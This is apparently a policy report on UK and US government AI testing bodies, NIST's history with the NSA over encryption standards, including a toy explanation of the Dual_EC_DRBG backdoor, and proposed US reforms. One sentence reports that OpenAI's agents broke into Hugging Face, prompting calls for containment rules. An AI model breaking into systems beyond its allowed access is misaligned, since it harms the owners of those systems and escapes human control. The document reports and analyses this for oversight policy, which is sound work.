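Transformer reported in mid-2026 that UK AISI had almost six times the US center's funding and more than three times its staff, but it did not give the British figures. The US center had about $15 million, which would put the British budget at a little under $90 million.

That fits the £66 million a year that the institute advertised on its website in 2025. At $1.33 to the pound, that is $88 million, or 5.9 times the American figure.

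The comparison slightly exaggerates the difference in spending on testing, because the British institute also pays for outside research. UK AISI puts its grant funding at more than £15 million. Even if all of that came out of a single year's budget, the remaining £51 million would be about four and a half times the US center's budget.

The staffing claim is harder to check because Transformer gave no headcount for either body, and an official British count of more than 30 researchers dates from May 2024, before much of the institute's growth. If both ratios are right, the British institute has nearly twice as much money per employee, which it could spend on computing, salaries or grants.

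No part of this budget is known to come from GCHQ or the Ministry of Defence.

### Why Britain's institute has fared better

Funding explains some of the difference in output, including the five months of work on Zero Energy, but not why the US center publishes so little about American models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the British total at more than 30 systems tested in two years. The US center's 40 or so evaluations are not directly comparable, but they gave it plenty of results to report, and publishing a short summary of a finished test costs little.

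Support from ministers probably matters more. Sunak made the institute a personal project, and Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election. In August 2025 the government appointed Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, as the prime minister's AI adviser. She was to split her time between the two jobs and report directly to the prime minister (Markson, 2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*). Chris Fall had much less influence at the White House when he ran the US center.

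The best-known threat to the institute came in July 2026. Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July, and within days his government broke up the science department that housed the institute. Times Higher Education's *DSIT’s likely abolition criticised by university and tech leaders* (2026) reported fears that research would become an afterthought. But according to the government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which serves the prime minister directly. Penketh's *All change in government departments for the tech sector* reported that the AI minister also began attending cabinet.

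GCHQ may have spoken up for the institute that month, but Burnham had his own reason to keep it, since he was creating an AI taskforce at the center of government. No British prime minister is known to have tried to close the institute or stop it from publishing. GCHQ has therefore never had to defend it in public, and its willingness to do so is as uncertain as the NSA's.

Parliamentary government protects the institute less than one might expect, because the institute has no founding statute and a prime minister can rearrange departments in a week, as Burnham did. The permanent civil service may help more. Ilott and Beaumont were career officials whose jobs did not depend on which party was in power. British ministers also seem less troubled by a tester's former employer. Leung became an adviser to the prime minister after working at OpenAI, whereas Collin Burns's time at Anthropic counted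 against him in Washington.

Britain also has fewer AI companies to protect. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its owner is American, and so are OpenAI and Anthropic. A bad report on one of their models might embarrass Lutnick, whose job includes promoting American industry, more than it would a British minister. Britain still has some reason to avoid criticizing these companies, because it wants them to invest there and needs their permission to test. So far the institute has run Zero Energy only on OpenAI's models, though it plans to test other companies' too.

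The American arguments for secrecy also apply less strongly in Britain. GCHQ has no known equivalent of the NSA's secret threshold, and American companies own the most valuable models. The British institute has still published about those models once they are on sale, despite the risk of theft.

The main security partner's job may also matter. The NSA can act on a result that the US center shares privately, but the NCSC has to persuade thousands of organizations to improve their defenses, which works best with evidence they are allowed to read. A hospital's finance director, for example, is unlikely to approve new servers because of a test that nobody may describe to her. When the Zero Energy results came out, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which warned that AI had changed the risks for every organization.

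## NIST and the NSA in cryptography since 1987

NIST, the US center's parent agency, has a much longer history with the NSA in cryptography. NIST sets encryption standards for civilian federal systems, and companies around the world copy them. The NSA employs far more people who can judge those standards than NIST does, and it also works to break codes.

### Why Congress chose a civilian agency

In September 1984 President Reagan issued NSDD-145, a directive that made the NSA's director the "national manager" for the security of government computers and telecommunications. It covered "other sensitive information" as well as classified systems. A committee led by an assistant secretary of defense, with 12 members from defense and intelligence agencies and 10 from civilian ones, would set the detailed policy. In a memo reproduced in EPIC's *Computer Security Act of 1987*, an NSA official wrote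 that the agency had "engineered" the directive.

Two years later John Poindexter, the national security adviser, issued a policy on a new category of "sensitive but unclassified" information, which included economic, industrial and agricultural data. Companies that sold access to databases feared that the NSA would restrict what they could offer. Poindexter's successor withdrew the policy in March 1987, after negotiating with Congress.

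The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987) records the arguments over who should be in charge. The NSA's director, William Odom, said the agency was already doing much of this work, so a civilian program would duplicate it. Representative Jack Brooks had warned at an earlier hearing that the NSA had a tendency "to classify everything". Bankers protected money transfers with the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher published by NIST's predecessor, the National Bureau of Standards, but the NSA had said it would not recertify DES after 1988. A BankAmerica manager testified that this had slowed the industry's work on encryption.

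In February 1987 the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, testified that the bill would let the government make full use of the NSA's expertise while a civilian body had final responsibility. Raymond Kammer, the Bureau's deputy director, also supported the bill, but he admitted that the NSA had technical skills that the Bureau lacked and was unlikely to acquire.

The Computer Security Act, which became law in January 1988, made the National Bureau of Standards (renamed NIST that August) responsible for protecting sensitive but unclassified information in federal computers. NIST was to draw on the NSA's advice "where appropriate", and the NSA kept responsibility for classified systems. Agres (1988) wrote in *Law Sets Up Nonmilitary Data Rules* that the law took control of decisions about protecting unclassified information away from the military. Congress has passed no such law for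 AI testing, and the NSA director now designates models under an executive order.

### The 1989 agreement

Fourteen months later, in March 1989, Kammer, by then NIST's acting director, and the NSA's director, William Studeman, signed a memorandum of understanding, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Commerce Department to Protect Sensitive Information* (1989). In the memorandum, NIST gave back to the NSA some of the authority it had received from Congress.

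The memorandum created a working group, with three members from each agency, to review technical security methods before NIST made them public and check that they were consistent with national security. If the agencies could not agree within 60 days, either could take the dispute to the secretaries of commerce and defense, and it could then go to the president through the National Security Council. NIST could not act on the matter until the dispute was resolved.

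Milton Socolar of the General Accounting Office criticized these terms before a House subcommittee that May. Under the act, the president could overrule a NIST standard but had to notify Congress and publish the decision. Socolar warned in *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum* (1989) that the memorandum let the NSA seek the president's intervention before a standard existed, and so without notice to Congress. NIST replied that the group would review only proposals for new research. Socolar thought that even this would let the NSA delay projects that NIST considered worthwhile.

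Socolar also objected that NIST had agreed to accept the NSA's security ratings of computer systems without re-evaluating them, and that the memorandum gave the NSA a list of research subjects, including cryptography, but gave NIST no matching list. He concluded that the NSA seemed to have kept "an influence the act was designed to diminish", although a determined commerce secretary could still resist it.

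In 1991 NIST proposed a digital signature standard that the NSA had designed. In 1994 NIST adopted the standard behind the Clipper chip, an NSA design for encrypted telephones in which the government would hold a copy of every key. Nearly all of the roughly 300 public comments NIST had received on Clipper were hostile.

### How Dual_EC_DRBG worked

The worst episode involved a random number generator. Encryption depends on secret numbers that an attacker cannot guess. Computers follow instructions exactly, so they are bad at producing such numbers. They collect a little real unpredictability, for example from the timing of keystrokes, and a generator uses it to produce as many random-looking numbers as they need.

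The generator keeps a secret number called its state. Whenever a program asks for random data, the generator uses the state to calculate an output and a new state. Anyone who learns the state can calculate all the later outputs and any encryption keys the computer makes from them.

Dual_EC_DRBG does this with two published constants, P and Q, which are points on an elliptic curve. A computer can quickly multiply such a point by a large number, but when NIST adopted the generator, there was no known practical way to work backward from the result to the number.

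A toy version of the generator that uses ordinary powers shows how the trick works. All results are remainders after division by 23, and the published constants are Q = 5 and P = 8. From a state *s*, the generator outputs Q*ˢ* and moves to the state P*ˢ*. The designer chose P to equal Q⁶ and kept the 6 secret.

1. The state is 7, which outsiders cannot see. The generator outputs 5⁷, which leaves a remainder of 17.
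2. The generator moves to its next state, 8⁷, which leaves 12.
3. The designer sees the output, 17, and raises it to the sixth power. This also leaves 12, so the designer now knows the secret state.
4. The designer calculates the next output, 5¹², which leaves 18, before the generator produces it.

The method works because (Q*ˢ*)⁶ equals (Q⁶)*ˢ*, which is P*ˢ*. An outsider could find the 6 by trying all 22 possibilities, but the real generator has about 10⁷⁷.

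The real generator also discarded 16 bits of each output, but this left at most 65,536 possibilities to try. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft explained the attack in a short conference talk in August 2007. They needed about 32 bytes of output, roughly what a web server sends openly at the start of an encrypted connection. They did not accuse anyone of planting the weakness.

The designers could have removed the doubt by deriving the constants from a public formula, so that nobody would know how P and Q were related. In 2004, John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, asked where Q had come from. According to emails that NIST later released, a consultant on the draft told Kelsey that the NSA had rejected using a public formula and had forbidden the consultant to discuss it in public.

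NIST published the generator anyway in June 2006, as one of four in its standard SP 800-90. There was little technical reason to use it, since it was far slower than the other three and cryptographers had already found that its output was not quite random. The standard described how to make new constants, but products that needed federal certification had to use the published ones. NIST left the generator in place after the 2007 talk.

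### The 2013 reports and the withdrawal

In September 2013, the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and ProPublica reported on NSA documents that Edward Snowden had leaked. The documents described a program that cost about $250 million a year and worked partly by influencing commercial encryption standards. The *Times* reported that internal memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness Shumow and Ferguson found. In December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million under a contract that made Dual_EC_DRBG the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening the product.

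NIST advised against using the generator within days of the first reports and removed it from the draft of its revised standard in April 2014.

Nobody has published the secret number, and the NSA has never admitted having it. In 2015 Michael Wertheimer, a former NSA research director, conceded only that the agency should have stopped supporting the generator once researchers showed that a back door was possible. But the refusal to derive Q openly, the leaked memos and the lack of any good reason to choose such a slow generator make it very likely that the NSA planted the weakness.

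Only someone who knows the secret number is supposed to be able to use such a back door, but that protection failed at Juniper Networks, which used Dual_EC_DRBG with a different Q in its firewalls. In December 2015 the company revealed that someone had tampered with its code, and researchers found that the intruder had replaced Juniper's Q in 2012. The intruder could then have read traffic the firewalls encrypted, without breaking the mathematics or adding a new generator.

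### The 2014 review and what NIST changed

NIST asked its outside advisers, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, to review how it made cryptographic standards. The committee recruited seven experts, including Ron Rivest, a co-inventor of the RSA cipher, and the computer scientist Edward Felten. The committee reported in July 2014.

The experts found that NIST had trusted the NSA too much and had not followed up warnings about the generator. The committee recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers, so that it could assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. It also recommended that NIST keep better records of how it reached decisions, use open competitions where possible, and involve academics more. Finally, it told NIST to review the rules that required it to work with the NSA and to ask for changes where those rules hindered its work.

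NIST kept its relationship with the NSA, which federal law still requires it to consult. But in 2016 it published a formal process for developing standards, which described the NSA's role and set out principles such as openness and technical merit. NIST also committed to reviewing its existing standards regularly.

The NSA's reputation also suffered. When it proposed two new ciphers, Simon and Speck, as international standards, experts from Germany, Japan, Israel and elsewhere objected, partly because they distrusted the agency. The International Organization for Standardization dropped both in 2018, although no critic had publicly identified a back door in either.

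### When the NSA made a cipher stronger

The history of DES is more favorable to the NSA. In the 1970s the Bureau asked for a cipher, IBM submitted one, and the Bureau relied on the NSA to check it. During this process IBM shortened the key to 56 bits and revised the cipher's substitution tables, which scramble small pieces of data. Neither IBM nor the NSA fully explained the tables, and critics suspected a back door.

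In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a new attack, differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and gradually works out the key from how the encrypted messages differ. It worked well against several other ciphers but poorly against DES, and even small changes to the tables made DES much weaker.

Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, explained why in 1994. The IBM team had discovered the attack by 1974 and designed the tables to resist it. The NSA already knew of the attack, and IBM agreed to keep it secret because it would have worked against many other ciphers. A declassified NSA history also credits the agency with helping to strengthen the tables. The critics were wrong about the tables, but nobody outside IBM and the NSA could have known this for more than a decade.

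The same history states that the NSA tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and that they compromised on 56. Removing eight bits makes a cipher 256 times faster to break by trying every key. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. A 48-bit key would have taken it about 13 minutes, and a 64-bit key more than a year and a half.

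The NSA protected DES against a clever attack that anyone might discover, but pushed for a weakness that mainly helped those with enormous computing power. In the 1970s, the NSA was probably better equipped to exploit that weakness than any other organization in the world.

### The open competitions

By 1997 NIST needed a replacement for DES, and it invited anyone in the world to submit one. It accepted 15 candidates. Cryptographers spent two years trying to break them, and entrants often attacked their rivals' designs. In 2000 NIST chose a cipher by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). The NSA advised NIST but did not design the winner. In 2003 the NSA approved AES for classified information, with the longer keys required for top secret.

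NIST used a similar process to prepare for quantum computers, which could eventually break the methods that most websites use to agree on keys. It called for post-quantum algorithms in 2016 and accepted 69 candidates the next year. Outsiders found serious flaws in some of them very late in the process. In 2022 Ward Beullens broke Rainbow, a finalist, in a weekend on a laptop. Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru then broke another candidate, SIKE, in about an hour, and neither algorithm became a standard.

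| Standard | Who designed it | How NIST or its predecessor chose it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES (1977) | IBM, with NSA involvement | Public call, secret review | Strong tables, but a short key |
| AES (2001) | Two Belgian cryptographers | Open competition | No practical attack publicly known |
| Dual_EC_DRBG (2006) | The NSA | Standards committee | Probable back door, withdrawn in 2014 |
| First post-quantum standards (2024) | International teams | Open competition | NIST still confident in December 2026 |

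An open competition reduces how much anyone has to trust the NSA, because hundreds of specialists examine the entries and many of them would become famous for finding a back door. It does not remove all suspicion. Daniel Bernstein, a cryptographer who took part in the post-quantum competition, sued NIST in 2022 for records of the NSA's involvement.

### December 2026

AI models then began to find weaknesses in older cryptography. AI companies had been discussing this privately with the government since the summer, according to VandeHei.

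The public learned on 2 December, from a joint warning by the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office, that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The officials saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA told the operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography.

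Nobody named the weakened algorithms, so engineers tried to infer them from the advice. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. These curves help protect a large share of web traffic. They include P-256, the curve whose constants Dual_EC_DRBG used, and Curve25519, which Bernstein designed without the NSA. If Valsorda is right about both, the weakness probably lies in the mathematics they share rather than in something the NSA hid in P-256.

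That would fit what Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) wrote three days later. They had separately found weaknesses that were "in the underlying mathematics and have always existed". The findings did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies withheld their methods.

NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it had assessed the recent results reported by Anthropic and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It urged organizations to move to them faster and called for a reassessment of how long the older methods would last.

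The cybersecurity expert Soghoian (2026) complained in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST, the agency responsible for civilian standards, had said very little. It named no algorithms and did not link to the statement from its home page. Soghoian noticed that NIST seemed to be assessing only the papers Anthropic had published on 30 November, about the lattice mathematics behind the post-quantum standards, and not the private disclosures. Outside cryptographers had no way to check those disclosures, but they could check the papers within days, and found them interesting but no threat to cryptography in use.

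Some of this secrecy is easy to justify. When a broken algorithm is named, criminals and foreign governments learn where to look, and banks and hospitals cannot replace it immediately. But secrecy also forces system owners to guess what to replace first. Soghoian feared a rushed and expensive migration that could itself take important systems down.

The reported pause in research is harder to defend. According to a Reuters story in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all stopped AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Two people familiar with the matter said the agency was also considering:

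- security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work
- limits on commercial users' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms
- a right for the NSA to see any significant code-breaking result first.

Reuters could not establish whether these would be binding or which agency would enforce them. The NSA disputes that it asked for a pause, as Barrett reported. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide that it gets to determine how companies do such work and "who sees what when". Someone in the government therefore probably asked for a pause, though perhaps not the NSA.

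A pause makes sense if the main danger is that China steals the results, but less sense if Chinese researchers can find the same weaknesses themselves. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months and noted that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. If those estimates applied to cryptography, the pause would have used up about two-thirds of the American lead. The government might also classify some foreign cryptographers' own work and forbid them to read it.

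### An agency that repairs flaws and exploits them

The NSA's two jobs of fixing security flaws and using them to spy conflicted long before AI testing began. The agency usually cannot do both with the same flaw, because Americans and foreigners use the same software and ciphers.

The NSA has kept some software flaws secret and disclosed others. According to the *Washington Post*, it used a flaw in Windows for more than five years, until a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole the attack code. The NSA warned Microsoft, which released a fix in March 2017. That May, the WannaCry worm used the code, by then published, to attack computers that had not been updated, and disrupted hospitals across England. But in January 2020 the NSA told Microsoft about a flaw that let attackers forge Windows security certificates, and let the company credit the agency publicly. The government has published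 the rules that agencies follow when they jointly decide whether to disclose a flaw, but it rarely publishes the decisions.

Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses that the AI companies found. It may have, but the evidence is too thin to say more. The one suggestive fact is that in 2015 the agency dropped P-256 from the algorithms it approved for national security systems while keeping the longer P-384. Valsorda likewise interprets the 2026 advice to mean that P-384 may be good enough for now but P-256 is not. However, in 2015 the NSA was also announcing a general move to stronger algorithms, and a longer curve is the cautious choice anyway. Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes discuss several other explanations in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* (2015).

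AI models that can find flaws weaken the argument for keeping flaws secret, because a secret flaw is valuable only while nobody else has it. RAND, a research organization, studied a collection of secret software flaws in 2017 and estimated that outsiders found and disclosed about 6% of them within a year. At that rate, a spy agency can use a flaw for a long time. But Anthropic and OpenAI both found cryptographic weaknesses within a few months, though they did not say whether these were the same ones. If several companies' models can find a flaw, Chinese models may soon find it too, and the NSA would do better to get it fixed.

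Giving the NSA a right to see companies' findings first would sharpen the conflict. For some period the NSA would know about a weakness that NIST, software makers and the public did not know about. It might use that time to prepare a fix, or to read foreign traffic while it still could. Outsiders could not tell which, because the NSA would say nothing in either case.

### Where the comparison with AI testing holds and where it fails

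With both DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, NIST needed expertise that only the NSA had, so it could not tell good advice from bad. Each time, the NSA supplied something it would not explain, and NIST accepted it. The NSA mostly deserved that trust with DES but probably did not with Dual_EC_DRBG. A classified benchmark for AI models requires the same kind of trust from civilians.

NIST's history in cryptography also shows that legal authority does not guarantee independence. NIST had clear statutory authority in 1988 and still signed the 1989 memorandum. The AI center has no statute and far fewer outside experts who can check its work. A law could still help, because Socolar could criticize the memorandum only by comparing it with the act.

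The NSA has much less reason to corrupt an AI evaluation than an encryption standard. A back door could let it read the messages of everyone who uses the standard. A false score for a model would give it nothing comparable, and might leave American networks unprepared. The NSA's main temptation in AI testing is to conceal the flaws that a model finds in other people's software.

Mistakes in AI testing are harder for outsiders to catch than mistakes in cryptographic standards. Shumow and Ferguson found the weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG by reading a published standard, but nobody outside the government can repeat a classified test of an unreleased model. A bad test does less lasting harm than a bad standard, though. Juniper was still selling firewalls with the generator nine years after NIST published it, whereas a mistaken score for a model matters much less once the model's successor comes out.

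Open competitions suit AI evaluation less well than cryptography. Cipher designers assume that an attacker knows everything except the key, so publishing a good cipher does not weaken it. AI test questions have to stay secret, so NIST could hold an open competition for testing methods but not for most of the questions. Such a competition would also have to be much quicker than the one for AES, which took almost five years.

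## Ways to keep security support without losing openness or breadth

The main proposals for reforming US testing would keep the security agencies involved. Some would add an outside check on the NSA, while others would give the center a legal basis, more money or a duty to publish. None had taken effect by early December 2026.

### An outside check on the NSA

The June 2026 executive order lets the NSA director help write the test for dangerous hacking ability and then decide which models pass the threshold. In October, Mingyan (Iris) Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, proposed two changes.

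One is for the Defense Department to pick federally funded research centers to assess the standards. These centers are run by universities or nonprofits and work for the government under long-term agreements. Liu named four candidates:

- the National Security Engineering Center at MITRE
- the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses
- MIT's Lincoln Laboratory
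- Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.

All four have experience in AI and cybersecurity, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. Liu bases the proposal on FedRAMP, the program in which independent assessors examine cloud services before federal agencies use them. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

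The plan addresses the risk that a secret benchmark has a fault nobody notices. Liu accepted that it would take time and resources but thought this manageable, because the centers already have defense contracts, technical staff and secure buildings. Time may be the tighter limit. A center could check the benchmark once, before anyone uses it, without delaying a release, but also checking each model's result would use up part of the government's 30 days.

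The assessors would be independent of the AI companies but not of the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. The center at the Institute for Defense Analyses works mainly for the NSA, so its analysts would be reviewing their biggest customer. Lincoln Laboratory or the Software Engineering Institute would be a safer choice. Having the assessor send its report to the congressional intelligence committees as well as to the NSA would also help, since the NSA could otherwise ignore it without anyone knowing.

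An earlier proposal, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, would create a research center of this kind for the Commerce Department. It could compete with industry for staff, and it would develop test methods and look for security risks. Such a laboratory would go further toward solving the problem the 2014 review found in cryptography, where NIST had too few experts to judge the NSA's advice. But it would probably cost more than the whole AI center does now.

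### Criteria for early access

Liu also proposes that NIST consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get a powerful model before the public does. The criteria would be based on an organization's function. A regional bank that the government had left out could then cite them to argue that it qualified.

Publishing the criteria for early access to models would take little beyond staff time, and it would give NIST something to lead under an order that only requires others to consult it. The criteria would give thieves some idea of who has a model early, but thieves could already guess that banks and power companies do.

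Developers also do not know which models count as covered. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the benchmark secret while publishing a rough screen based on computing power or capabilities. Export controls on hardware already work this way, with public limits on measures such as processor speed. A screen based on computing power would reveal nothing about the NSA's test questions, but it would miss a small model that was unusually good at hacking. A capability screen would be more accurate but would reveal more. The government could limit what it revealed by setting the public screen well below the secret threshold, so that exceeding it meant only that a review was likely.

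### What the center lives on

Transformer reported a budget of roughly $15 million for the center in 2026. Congress supplied $10 million of that, or "up to" $10 million according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The rest was half of a two-year loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, so about a third of the budget is temporary. If the loan ends and Congress keeps its share the same, the center will have to cut back.

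Two proposals from 2026 would raise its funding:

| | Amount per year | Compared with 2026 | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding in 2026 | About $15 million | – | – |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million, 2027–2032 | One-third more | Approved in committee; no known House vote |
| Great American AI Act | $100 million, 2027–2029 | Nearly seven times as much | Discussion draft |

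These bills would only authorize the money. Congress would still have to provide it in a separate appropriations law, and it could provide less.

### The bill to write the center into law

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act on 18 June 2026. His cosponsors included Brian Babin, the science committee's chairman, and Valerie Foushee, a Democrat (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Security and Innovation Act*, 2026). The committee approved the bill unanimously a week later.

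The $20 million figure is lower than its supporters wanted. Roll Call reported that Obernolte called it "insufficient" and offered, then withdrew, an amendment to raise it to $100 million. Babin also favored a higher figure. Transformer attributed the limit to a procedural rule that stops such bills from going above a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee.

The version before the committee was the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026). It would give the center yet another name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and several more useful things:

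- It would establish the center in NIST by law for five years, so a commerce secretary could no longer abolish it alone.
- The director would have a place in any White House interagency process on AI policy, and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council.
- The center would publish a definition of the AI systems it covers, after coordinating with the Director of National Intelligence and others.
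- The commerce secretary could hire up to 15 technical experts for it outside the normal pay rules, at up to the vice president's salary.
- The secretary would report to Congress every year on the center's budget, its staffing gaps, and its consultations with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies.

The place in White House discussions is a response to Mythos and Fable, where the center's director was not among the officials who first weighed in. The annual report would fill a gap in the public evidence, because lawmakers would learn each year how much the security agencies were involved. The secretary could use it to disclose whether those agencies were lending staff or supplying test questions.

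The bill does much less for openness. Its first draft, dated 16 June, would have required the center to publish its standards and guidelines (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Security and Innovation Act*, 2026), but the committee's version dropped this requirement six days later. Both versions let the director decide whether to publish an evaluation. That would give some legal support to a director determined to publish, but the secretary appoints the director and could probably find a more cautious one.

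Both versions also bar the center from publishing information from a developer without the developer's consent. This protects trade secrets, but a company could argue that a score for its unreleased model counts as information from the developer. Moonshot could not make that argument about a model the center had downloaded from the internet. Unless the bill defines developer information more clearly, it could make permanent the current pattern of regular reports on Chinese models and almost none on American ones.

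The House has taken no known action on the bill since June. The American Institute of Physics' tracker, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), lists the committee vote as the latest step. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

The Senate has its own bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act. Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026) reported in February that Todd Young and Maria Cantwell were reintroducing the bill, which would authorize the center to develop voluntary standards and benchmarks. According to MeriTalk, John Hickenlooper and Marsha Blackburn joined them, and the bill would also set up testbeds with the national laboratories. An earlier version passed committee in 2024 but did not advance beyond that stage, and the new one is not known to have done so either.

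### The larger bills

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted a more ambitious plan, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It would have the commerce secretary set up the center but would not require it to be in NIST. FedScoop reported that the draft would authorize $100 million a year, slightly more than Britain spends on its institute.

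The draft would also broaden the center's work. The center would develop ways to detect and label AI-generated content, a subject NIST dropped from its research agreements in 2025. It would also study how models reach their answers, test models with allies, and encourage standards for AI in medicine and agriculture.

The draft ran into trouble because it would also have overridden many state AI laws. Industry, civil society and labor groups all opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Its sponsors then began to advance parts of it separately.

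One of these parts is the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced with four other members on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Large developers would have to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and hire independent auditors to check that they followed those plans. The biggest developers would also need an assessment from a government-licensed organization.

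The earlier draft would have assigned that licensing to the center. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) assigns it instead to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, which is probably better for the center. Developers lend it models with the safeguards turned off partly because it cannot punish them for what it finds.

The bill addresses secrecy differently, since the public would learn about risks from developers even if the government published nothing. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) welcomed it with reservations in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted the Energy and Commerce Committee to take it up in September. After OpenAI's agents broke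 into Hugging Face, he also wanted to add language on containing models. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the bill as pending in the committee in September, and there is no sign that it has moved since.

### The annual defense bill

Congress passes a defense authorization act every year, so members often attach unrelated measures to it. The legal research group LawAI cites the Nunn-Lugar program, a highly successful nonproliferation effort that began as a proposed amendment to a defense bill.

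The act for fiscal 2026 mostly strengthened the Pentagon's own testing. Section 1533 required the defense secretary to set up a team to assess AI models. Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025) linked this to an AI Action Plan task for the center, NIST and the intelligence agencies to help the Pentagon refine its rules for responsible AI. The act also banned the department from using DeepSeek's models but allowed waivers for research and evaluation, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Military testers can therefore study Chinese models themselves.

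In October 2026 senators from both parties proposed going further, with a bill that would have the defense secretary create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The bill might improve military AI, but it would also give the Pentagon another source of information on developers, leaving it with less need for a civilian tester.

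The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December 2026, has nine divisions, including one on water projects and one on forests, but none devoted to the center. One of them could still contain a short provision, but neither the bill on the center nor the FRONTIER Act is known to have been attached. The session is about to end, so both will probably have to be reintroduced in 2027.

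### A duty to publish

A law requiring the center to publish its evaluations would be the most direct remedy for the June 2026 halt. Senator Budd and Representative Khanna both pressed the administration on the halt, but no member of Congress is known to have proposed such a law.

The failure also predates the halt. The Congressional Research Service noted that the center's original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

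Suppose the center had a duty to publish. It finishes testing an American model on 1 March, and the company releases the model on 1 April.

1. By 1 May the center publishes a summary of what it tested, how it did so and roughly what it found.
2. It puts dangerous details, such as prompts that defeat a safeguard, in a classified annex for the relevant congressional committees.
3. The commerce secretary can hold back part of the summary for 90 days. To extend this, the secretary has to give the committees a new written reason each time.
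4. After a year only the president can keep the passage secret, and has to notify Congress.

Who has to act matters more than the exact periods. In June 2026, a few officials could stop publication with one instruction, without giving an end date. Under this rule, they would have to keep justifying the decision to people who could read the withheld material.

Each element has a precedent. Congress often requires unclassified reports with a classified annex. The FRONTIER Act would make developers justify redactions in the documents they publish. The Software Engineering Institute, one of Liu's proposed assessors, runs a center that normally publishes software flaws 45 days after receiving a report, whether or not the vendor has fixed them.

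A legal duty to publish would add little extra work, because the center has already written up many of its results for developers. The larger risk is that companies would stop volunteering their models. British experience suggests they would tolerate some bad publicity, but the British institute chooses what to publish and can be tactful. A legal duty would remove some of that flexibility. The law could reduce the risk by letting developers see a draft and correct errors, while stating that the test results belong to the government.

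### Would published results help attackers?

A working method for getting around a safeguard could save a criminal weeks of effort, so it belongs in the annex. A model's score on hacking tests can be published, because once the model is on sale, anyone with an account can find out that it is good at hacking, and a bank that knows this can prepare.

An evaluation body could delay publishing a general statement that a safeguard is weak, which would usually give the developer time to fix the problem first. Nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model, but publishing a weakness in its safeguards adds little risk because users can remove the safeguards anyway.

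The risk of theft is greatest for unreleased models, so the duty in the example begins only when the company releases the model. It would not cover a model that a company keeps for its own use. Congress could still require a classified report on such models. The public would not see the report, but the executive branch would no longer be the only part of government informed about them.

Secrecy also creates security risks. The Congressional Research Service warned that storing sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target. The NSA has already had hacking tools stolen.

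### Money for work outside security

Congress could also protect broader research by reserving part of the center's budget for it. A fifth of $20 million would be $4 million, enough for a small team studying discrimination or how chatbots affect their users. No bill on the center is known to reserve money this way, and no prominent sponsor has come forward.

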